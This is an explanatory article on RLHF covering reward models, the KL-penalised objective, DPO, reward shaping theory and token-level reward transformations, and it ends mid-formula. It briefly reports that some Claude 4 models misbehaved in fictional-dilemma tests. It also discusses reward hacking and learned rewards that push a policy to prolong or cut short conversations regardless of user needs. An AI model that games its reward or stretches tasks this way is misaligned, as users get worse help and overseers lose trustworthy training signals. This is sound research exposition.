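# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Shaped Rewards and the Absence of Constraint Guarantees

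## How human comparisons become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and can then score any output. A training algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential form of the method in 2017, for video games and simulated robots. Since 2022, developers have used it widely to turn language models, which are first trained only to predict text, into assistants that follow instructions.

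Comparisons are useful because many goals are hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a clean backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning deals with systems that act, observe the result and act again. The state is the situation at a given moment, and the action is what the system does in it. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions, usually a set of probabilities over actions for each state. Each action earns a reward, a single number. Later rewards usually count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The return is the discounted total. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

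Suppose a cleaning robot is in a corridor of three squares, with its charging dock in the third. The state is the square the robot stands on, and the actions are "left" and "right". A move that reaches the dock earns 10, any other move earns −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the first square, two moves to the right give a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the robot first moves left into the wall, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A learning algorithm that tries both will shift probability towards going right because the return is higher, so nobody has to tell the robot which way to go.

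A language model fits this scheme in two ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. Each prompt then has one action and one reward, so the discount factor has no effect. Alternatively, each action is a single token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Both descriptions give an answer the same probability, since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In practice, engineers mix the two, scoring the answer as a whole while applying some other terms token by token.

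### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an Atari game or a simulated robot and asked which was better. While the policy acted and trained on the current reward estimate, software chose pairs of clips of its behaviour for people to compare, and the reward network was refitted to all the comparisons collected so far. A typical comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. On some tasks, the method did better than training on the task's real reward. The researchers thought this might be because human feedback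 can supply a "better-shaped reward".

Other researchers then applied the approach to text, first to continue passages in a given style and to write summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to instructions of all kinds. They built their InstructGPT models at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3, and later accounts treat their method as standard.

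The procedure begins with imitation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write example answers to prompts. These and other prompts made up a demonstration set of about 13,000. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers. Here, "base model" means the model produced by this supervised training, which reinforcement learning later changes, not the raw text predictor before it.

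For about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Two labellers agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, even where a request might lead to harm, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In both cases the labeller gives only a single ranking, which doesn't record whether an answer came last because it was dangerous or because it was dull.

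The reward model turns these orderings into numbers. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model of 6 billion parameters, removed the layer that predicts the next token, and had the network output a single score instead. To connect scores with choices they used an assumption that Christiano and colleagues had also made and that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

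P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 2, the higher-scoring answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 88%. With a gap of 4, it wins about 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

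Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser). The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, so little changes, but it rises to about 2.13 when the winner is 2 points below, and the update then pushes the two scores towards the right order.

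To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences correctly 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. The accuracy on the unseen group is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, so a reward model predicts a labeller's preferences about as well as another labeller would. It still ranks more than a quarter of pairs differently from the labeller, no doubt including some pairs on which people disagree.

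The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every answer's score leaves each predicted choice unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that even adding a different amount for each prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training aims at. The comparisons therefore do not fix where zero lies, and researchers set it by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero, while Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average. A score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, so it cannot show on its own whether an answer is acceptable.

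### What the reinforcement learning maximises

Once the reward model is trained, human labelling stops for the time being. The policy starts as a copy of the base model, and OpenAI gave it about 31,000 further unlabelled prompts. The policy writes an answer to each prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes answers that score better than expected more likely and the rest less likely, in steps small enough to keep training stable.

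Maximising the score alone would be unwise, because the reward model learned from answers that resemble the base model's and may be badly wrong about anything else. The objective therefore includes a charge for moving away:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the base model, and the average is over prompts and the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the base model would seldom produce. If the policy makes an answer ten times as likely as the base model does, the penalty, weighted by β, lowers that answer's score by 2.3β. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing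 onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). Divide it by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and gather everything under one logarithm. What remains is the average of

log[ π(y | x) / ( π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) ) ].

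The expression under the fraction line is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that its values add up to some number Z(x) and not to one. Dividing by Z(x) repairs that. Call the repaired distribution π⁺. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π⁺) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never below zero and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π⁺ itself:

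π⁺(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The last two columns give their probabilities in the optimal policy for two values of β.

| Answer | Base probability | Score | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
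|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 38% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 34% | 66% |

With β at 1, answer C more than triples its share but still trails B, which started with a higher probability. Halving β weakens the base model's influence, and C takes two thirds of the probability. A real language model has far too many possible answers to compute Z(x), so PPO approximates the solution from samples and may not reach it exactly. The formula still describes the target, and many provable results about RLHF start from it.

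Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same target by training the language model directly on the comparisons. It rearranges the formula to express the score in terms of the policy, so that r(x, y) equals β log( π⁺(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term, β log Z(x), that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so this term cancels. The resulting loss uses the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores, and the paper's subtitle fairly calls the language model "secretly a reward model". DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, the weight β and the solution.

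This training works well for changing what a language model usually does. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should draw only on the text supplied, such as summarising, Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. These gains are real, but they are all changes in how often something happens.

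### Where the scores come from now

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of the training signal, and Murphy lists two alternatives. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judges the responses, and people may contribute only a written rubric for it to follow. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests.

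According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4, its 2025 model family, used standard RLHF data from chat conversations. Some of those models misbehaved in tests built around fictional dilemmas, and Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it has since changed its safety training significantly. The newer training combines documents in line with its "constitution", a written statement of the values and rules it wants Claude to follow, with high-quality chat data and varied training environments.

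Anthropic still uses human choices in training its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, mentions paid workers who help to improve the models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the kinds of text in the corpus. However, Anthropic now states that the goal of the later training stages is behaviour that matches the constitution, and it uses the same description for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

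OpenAI's documents are less clear on this point. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists material from vendors and experienced professionals, users' interactions with its products, and synthetic data from its own earlier models, but has no separate entry for human comparisons. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but a person, a model or a program can do such grading. Neither the training summary nor the Sonnet 5 card's account of training gives proportions. The safest reading is that human comparisons are still one of several training inputs at Anthropic, with a smaller role than in 2025, and that their weight at OpenAI is unknown.

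Whether a person, an AI model or a program does the judging, reinforcement learning receives a number and makes outputs that score highly more likely. An AI judge's comparisons can be fitted with the same Bradley-Terry model as a person's. A program that checks code returns a 1 or a 0, which is already a reward.

Claude's constitution contains what the Sonnet 5 card calls "hard constraints", rules that the model must follow even where it judges them to be wrong. When training enforces such a rule through a reward, an answer that breaks the rule gets a lower score than one that keeps it, just as a dull answer gets a lower score than a lively one. The scores rank the answers but may not forbid any of them.

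## Reward shaping, and why a reward learned from comparisons is shaped

A reward can define a goal precisely and still be of little use for learning how to reach it. If a robot gets a point only when it arrives at a distant dock, it may wander for hours before it gets one, and until then it can't tell which actions are better. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These additions may change which behaviour is best, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the ones that never do. Their theorem also helps explain why rewards learned from human comparisons work as well as they do, and one way they go wrong.

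A robot moves between a start S, a waypoint W and a goal G. From S it can only move to W. From W it can move to G, which ends the task, or back to S. Reaching G gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route from S has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and circling between S and W forever has a return of 0.

### A bonus that backfires

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every arrival at W, because W is on the way to the goal. The direct route now returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. But a robot that keeps turning back at W collects the bonus every two moves. Its return is 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / 0.19, or about 2.63, so the best policy under this reward never reaches G.

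Researchers have run into this in practice. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

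### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the robot leaves. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set the potential of any state that ends the task to zero. For a move from s to s′, add to the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that, whatever potential the designer chooses, the shaped task has exactly the same optimal policies as the original one. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each in the usual way:

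[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The last term also disappears, either because the task ends in a state with potential zero or because discounting shrinks the term away. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every path from the same starting state by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best on the original reward also falls 0.1 short on the shaped one.

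In the example, let W have a potential of 0.5 and let S and G have zero. The move from S to W then gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the move from W to G gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and turning back gives −0.5. The direct route returns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, as it did originally. Each lap of the circle returns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by circling, but it still gets the encouragement the designer wanted on its first move.

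Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely make other changes. For instance, a bonus of 0.1 at W does no harm here, because the direct route returns 1 and circling returns only 0.53. If the goal were worth 0.4, the same bonus would make circling better, by 0.53 to 0.46. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given environment, which include more than potential-based shaping. But to use the others, the designer must know something about which actions are best, which is usually what the training is meant to find out.

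A potential changes how quickly a system learns. Many algorithms keep estimates, called Q-values, of the return to expect from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential is therefore a first guess about how promising each state is. A poor guess slows learning but doesn't change which policies are optimal.

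### The optimal advantage

The most useful guess would be the correct one. Write V*(s) for the optimal value of a state, the highest expected return the robot can get from there. In the example, V*(S) is 0.9, V*(W) is 1, and V*(G) is 0 because nothing more happens after the goal. With V* as the potential, the shaped reward for a move is

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

The first two terms are the return from making this move and acting as well as possible afterwards. The last term is the return from acting as well as possible from this move on. Their difference is the optimal advantage, A*, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. Both moves to the right have an advantage of zero. Turning back has an advantage of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, because the detour delays the goal by two moves, which reduces its value from 1 to 0.81.

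| | Original reward | Bonus of 0.5 at W | Potential of 0.5 at W | V* as potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move S to W | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Move W to G | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Move W to S | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.19 |
| Return of the direct route | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Return of circling | 0 | 2.63 | 0 | −0.9 |

With the optimal advantage as its reward, the robot does not need to plan, because the move with the highest immediate reward in each state is the right one. The −0.19 measures the return lost by turning back, and it would be the same whether turning back were merely slow or forbidden.

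A designer who could compute V* would already have solved the task. But people who watch a robot often have a fair idea of whether it is making progress, and a reward learned from their comparisons may reflect that.

### Signs of shaping in the experiments of 2017

The experiments that established the method contain some evidence of this. Besides human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues used synthetic labels, for which a program preferred whichever clip had earned more of the task's built-in reward. This let them measure how much worse a system performs when it learns from comparisons instead of the reward itself. On simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 synthetic labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the built-in reward. Training with 1,400 did slightly better, which they suggested was "perhaps because the learned reward function is slightly better shaped".

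The researchers suggested that the fitted network gives positive rewards to all behaviour that typically precedes high reward, but they did not test this explanation. The program judged clips only by the reward inside them, so its labels did not reflect what happened after a clip ended. A perfect fit would therefore have reproduced the built-in reward, up to a constant, with no added shaping. If the learned reward was better shaped, it was because the network fit imprecisely and spread credit from rewarding moments to similar or neighbouring ones.

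Human labels differ from synthetic ones because people can see where a clip is heading. On the robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, except on the Ant, a simulated walking robot, where they did significantly better. The researchers had given contractors written instructions to look first at whether the robot was "standing upright" and to use its speed only to break ties. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Favoring an upright robot is a form of shaping, although the researchers introduced it through their instructions.

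In the racing game Enduro, the raters seem to have shaped the reward without being asked to. A system that plays at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it has little to learn from, and synthetic labels based on the game's reward do not help much. Human raters, however, tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. With 5,500 of their comparisons, the system did better than A3C, a standard algorithm trained on the game's own reward, and about as well as another algorithm, DQN. The instructions had asked raters to judge only what they saw in the clip, but they apparently also gave credit for what it was leading to.

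This evidence is thin. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while the synthetic and ordinary curves average five runs in robotics and three in Atari games (with small exceptions), so the Ant and Enduro results could partly be luck. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. The system never got past the first level of Qbert with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Human judgement can shape a reward helpfully, but these experiments can't show how often it does.

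### Judging by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an account in which human comparisons routinely produce shaped rewards. The standard method assumes that people compare clips by the total reward inside each (the partial return). Suppose a rater sees one clip of the robot moving from S to W and another of it moving from W to S. Neither clip contains any reward, so the standard assumption predicts that the rater is equally likely to choose either. Most people would pick the clip in which the robot gets closer to the goal.

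People may instead judge by regret, which is how much the decisions in a clip reduce the available return. For a single move, regret is the negative of the optimal advantage. The move to W has a regret of 0, and the move back has 0.19. The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into the probability of a choice, then gives a 55% chance that the rater prefers the move to W. If the goal were worth 10, the difference would be 1.9 and the chance 87%.

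For a longer clip, the regrets add up. Without discounting and without chance in the environment, the values of all the intermediate states cancel, and the total is

V*(first state) − [reward inside the clip + V*(last state)].

A rater who judges this way considers what happened, how promising the situation is at the end, and how promising it was at the start.

The central step in Knox and colleagues' argument is that the fitting procedure is the same on both assumptions. It fits a function g so that the difference between the two clips' totals of g predicts the choice. With the same data, g approximates the reward if people choose by partial return, and the optimal advantage if they choose by regret. Engineers then call g a reward and train a policy to maximise its sum.

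In principle this mistake does no harm, because the optimal advantage is the original reward shaped with V* as the potential, so both have the same optimal policies. Knox and colleagues also prove this directly. If the highest reward available in every state is zero, no policy can have a return above zero, so a policy that always takes a zero-reward action is optimal for any discount factor.

They tested this speedup in 100 small grid environments, where a simulated agent moves between cells that contain rewards and penalties. They fitted g to 100,000 synthetic comparisons that followed the regret model without error. A standard learning algorithm then needed less experience with the fitted function than with the true reward. This confirms that the function is helpfully shaped if people judge by regret, but because the comparisons were synthetic, it cannot show whether people do judge that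 way.

On that question, Knox and colleagues rely on *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. It reports that regret fitted a set of real human preferences better than partial return did, and that the regret model needed fewer labels. The paper acknowledges that the model assumes raters can recognise good and bad decisions, which is less likely where they lack expertise. The model also assumes that they prefer a sound decision to a lucky outcome, so that a winning lottery ticket counts as a bad purchase. The researchers suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or interface design influences which they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) continues with this idea and, as its title indicates, treats the way people judge as something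 a researcher can influence.

Suppose that raters look ahead but misjudge the prospects. By the theorem about potentials, their mistakes leave the optimal policy unchanged, provided they subtract at departure what they credited on arrival. For example, a rater might think S is worth 2 and W is worth 0.5, and judge each move by its reward plus the discounted prospects after it minus the prospects before it. At W, turning back scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, and going on to G scores only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A robot that always took the highest-scoring move would circle forever. But the rater's mistaken values still form a potential, so a robot that maximises the discounted total from S will go to G, with a return of −1.1 against −2 for circling. If raters reward progress but overlook its loss, they recreate the problem seen with the bonus at W and the cyclist who rode in circles.

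Some comparisons cannot show whether a reward is shaped. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that, in a deterministic environment, regret and partial return predict the same choices when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the clips then have the same starting value and an ending value of zero. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons of complete episodes cannot distinguish a reward from its potential-based variants, as long as the potential is equal in all starting states. In the example, the original reward and the version with 0.5 at W would fit such comparisons equally well. The network's design and training determine which one it learns, but both lead to the same optimal policy.

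### A constant that comparisons cannot detect

The argument that the mistake does no harm holds only if the best action in every state scores exactly zero. Real data do not ensure this, because researchers usually show raters clips of equal length. Adding the same number to every action's score then does not change any predicted choice, just as with whole answers.

If we add 0.2 to the reward for each move in the example, both moves to the right score 0.2 and turning back scores 0.01. The moves are still ranked correctly, and a robot that always took the highest-scoring move would go straight to G. But reinforcement learning maximises the total reward, and the direct route now returns 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, while circling returns (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) / 0.19 = 1.1. Because every move now earns a positive reward, even a bad one, the robot keeps circling and never reaches G. Any constant above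 about 0.11 has this effect.

A negative constant has the opposite effect. Suppose the robot could also drop from S into a ditch, which ends the task and earns nothing. This move has an advantage of −0.9. If we subtract 1.2 from the reward for every move, the ditch scores −2.1 in one step, while the two steps to the goal score −1.2 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −2.28. The robot now prefers the ditch because ending the task early avoids the second penalty.

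The constant would be harmless in a task that never ends, because adding 0.2 to every move is the same as giving every state a potential of −2 (0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2). But when a task can end, the definition in Skalse and colleagues requires the final state to have a potential of zero, so the last move would have to earn an extra 2. It earns only an extra 0.2, and the missing 1.8 is the discounted value of all the 0.2s the robot gives up by stopping.

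Different comparisons could determine the constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparing fragments of every length determines the reward of every possible move, if people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts and the data are unlimited. But some of those comparisons would be between one move and no move at all, which is a strange question to ask a rater.

More practically, Knox and colleagues propose continuing to count time steps after the task ends. The robot stays in its final state, and each further step earns zero by definition. Clips of equal length can then contain different numbers of real moves. Compare a clip in which the robot moves from W to G and waits one step with a clip in which it moves from W to S and back to W. Their total advantages are 0 and −0.19, so the first clip should usually be preferred. Adding 0.2 to each real move changes the totals to 0.2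 and 0.21, which slightly favors the second clip. The constant now leads to wrong predictions, so fitting the data reduces it.

The researchers tried this in 30 grid environments with clips three steps long. Including the steps after termination moved the best score in each state closer to zero, especially with more data, though it did not reach zero. Without those steps, the fitted function performed poorly as a reward. The constant does not affect choosing the highest-scoring action directly.

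The remaining error can still determine whether a policy finishes the task. Knox and colleagues looked at loops, which are stretches of behaviour that end in the state where they began, and found the highest total that the fitted function gives any loop. Without discounting, if that total is positive, a policy that maximises the total will never stop, because repeating the loop always adds more. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will end the task by whichever exit gives the highest total. In the example, the loop through S and W has a total of −0.19 under the exact advantage and 0.21 with the constant added.

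To test this, they compared maximising the total with simply taking the highest-scoring action in 90 very small grids, at most five cells high and two wide. The best policy ends the task in 60 of the grids and continues forever in the other 30. They ran each grid with three data set sizes, two clip lengths, and preferences with and without noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, their prediction from the loop rule of which method would do better was correct. In the remaining two, both methods were close to optimal.

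The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers derived the rule from 90 small grids and tested it on a set of the same size and description, apparently the same one. All the preferences were synthetic, and each algorithm ran with a single random seed. The example shows that the rule's logic is sound even without the experiment. It is not known how often a fitted function will have a loop with a positive total, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out what determines this.

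Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by making every episode the same length or, in the Atari games, hiding the end of an episode from the system. When a simulated robot fell over, the episode continued and the robot received a penalty. They said they did this because ending the episode when the robot fell would reveal part of the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths are common partly because learned rewards perform badly without them.

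### Advantages in language-model training

In a conversation with several turns, the user's reply to each answer leads to a new state. The training behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT scores each answer and ignores later turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. Knox and colleagues consider this hard to justify if the reward model estimates a reward, because rewards in a task with several steps are meant to be summed. The comparisons can't be used to choose a discount factor, because each is between single answers and the fitted function is the same whichever factor is chosen.

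If labellers judge by regret, the difficulty disappears. Suppose a user asks for help with a contract and doesn't say which country it is for. A labeller may prefer a clarifying question to a confident guess, even though the question gives no help yet, because the conversation will go better. The score then includes the value of later turns, so choosing the best-scoring answer each time is the right policy. This reading changes how we interpret the training program's output, but not the program itself.

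Under this reading, labellers have the difficult task of judging where an answer will lead without seeing the replies it would bring. The reading also removes the protection that shaping offers against their mistakes. A consistent error about how well a conversation will go cancels when training maximises the total reward over many turns, as it did for the rater who overvalued S. The error remains when training maximises the reward for each answer separately, so an answer that only seems likely to lead to a good outcome gets the higher score.

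The two interpretations hardly differ for a question that needs a single answer. No later turns follow, so the optimal advantage is the answer's score minus the best possible score for that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the policy that training aims for, and neither does adding the same constant to every answer's score.

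The constant stops being harmless when developers add up a learned score over a whole conversation, or over the steps of a longer task that the policy can end. If a typical turn scores above zero, the policy gets more total reward by prolonging the conversation, and if it scores below zero, by cutting it short, regardless of what the user needs. Knox and colleagues warn that training often introduces such a bias even when the data include steps after termination. They considered this particularly important because RLHF was the main safeguard for language models in 2023. They measured the bias only in grid environments.

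## Terms added to the learned reward in language-model training

Few developers train a language model on the reward model's raw score. They add penalties, distribute the score across the answer's tokens, rescale it or clip extreme values, usually to make training faster or more stable. Some of these changes also alter the optimal policy, which developers do not always intend.

When a language model writes a single answer, the only randomness is in the policy's choice of tokens, so without discounting, only the total reward for each complete answer matters. The optimal policy weights the base model's probabilities by exp(total/β), where the total excludes the KL penalty. Adding the same amount to the total for every answer to a prompt therefore changes nothing, and multiplying every total by a positive number c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Any change to the totals that isn't a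 combination of these two gives an optimum that changing β could not produce.

### The KL penalty, token by token

The objective contains a single KL charge for the whole answer, but PPO implementations usually collect it in instalments. In the standard formula, as *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) gives it, each token yₜ earns

−β log( π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ),

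and the last token also earns the reward model's score. These logarithms add up to the logarithm for the whole answer. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, where the base model gives 0.25, 0.4 and 0.9. With β at 1, the charges are 0.69, −0.69 and 0. The second token earns a credit because the policy has made it less likely, and the total is zero, as it should be for an answer that both models find equally probable.

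Applying the penalty in parts at each step, rather than all at once at the end, is potential-based shaping, with the negative of the penalty accumulated so far as the potential. Splitting the penalty this way therefore doesn't change which policy is optimal, though the penalty itself is designed to do so.

Discounting can unintentionally change which answers the reward favours. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount factor of 0.999 per token, so a score given at the 500th token counts for about 61% of what it would at the first. Because scores shrink as answers grow, discounting slightly favours short answers when the score is positive and long ones when it is negative.

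### Spreading one score over the tokens

Chan, Sun and colleagues note in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that the token-level penalties carry no information about how to raise the score. The reward model gives a single score at the end of the answer, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of several hundred tokens contributed to it. The reward model is a transformer network, which combines information from different tokens using numerical attention weights. Their method, Attention Based Credit, takes these weights from the reward model's last layer, rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer's tokens, and gives each token that share of the score.

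If an answer scores 6 and its three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the tokens receive 3, 1.8 and 1.2. These shares preserve the total only if they replace the original 6. The first formula in Chan and colleagues' paper keeps the 6 and adds the shares, for a total of 12. They argue that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the shares are potential-based, but the theorem for tasks that end requires the potential to end at zero, and theirs ends at the answer's score. Their conclusion still holds when the score is the only reward, because doubling every total keeps the answers in the same order. It fails with a KL penalty, because doubling the scores is the same as halving β.

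Their second formula is a weighted average of the shares and the original final score, which keeps the total at 6. Every answer's total reward is unchanged, so without discounting, no theorem about potentials is needed to show that the optimal policy stays the same whatever the weights are.

Chan and colleagues held the total reward constant and compared giving it all at the end, dividing it among tokens by attention, and dividing it equally. When they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, dividing the reward by attention matched the best reward of ordinary RLHF in fewer than half the steps. The average reward during training was 8.32 with attention, 7.21 with all the reward at the end, and 6.60 with equal division. On summaries, attention had a slight advantage (9.18 against 9.03 for both alternatives). In single-turn dialogue, equal division did nearly as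 well as attention (6.44 against 6.55), while giving all the reward at the end reached 5.78. Much of the benefit in dialogue seems to come from giving some reward before the end rather than from identifying which tokens mattered.

Attention weights are never negative, so a bad sentence in a well-scored answer still receives a positive share of the reward. *SCAR* (2025) criticises them as a heuristic proxy and instead uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total according to what each piece of text contributes. *RED* (2024), another redistribution method, argues that DPO can implicitly perform any such redistribution. That is plausible, because DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of whole answers. None of these methods corrects the score. Chan and colleagues warn that easier optimisation could worsen overfitting to the reward model, although they did not see this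 in their experiments.

### Centring, scaling and clipping

Centring subtracts a reference score, such as the score of an answer the base model wrote to the same prompt. On average, this removes the same amount from the score of every answer to that prompt, so the optimum does not change.

Scaling the reward changes its balance with the KL penalty, whose coefficient is β. If the scores' running standard deviation is 4, dividing by it is equivalent to multiplying β by 4. If the lowest and highest scores so far are 20 points apart, rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 is equivalent to multiplying β by 20. Because these statistics change during training, the effective β also changes, in a way few developers would choose.

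Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. All answers above it then tie, and the choice among them depends on the base model's probabilities. This change deliberately protects against absurdly high scores, but it also ignores real differences among very good answers.

### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues compared several such transformations and proposed their own, Preference as Reward (PAR), based on two design principles. First, the reward should be bounded, because large rewards make the returns vary widely. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict those returns, and poor predictions make the policy updates erratic. Second, the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off, because in their experience improving on low scores is fairly safe, while very high scores often come from exploiting the reward model's errors.

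The logistic function σ has both properties once the scores are centred. For M reference answers to the same prompt, with scores r₁ to r_M, PAR replaces the score r with
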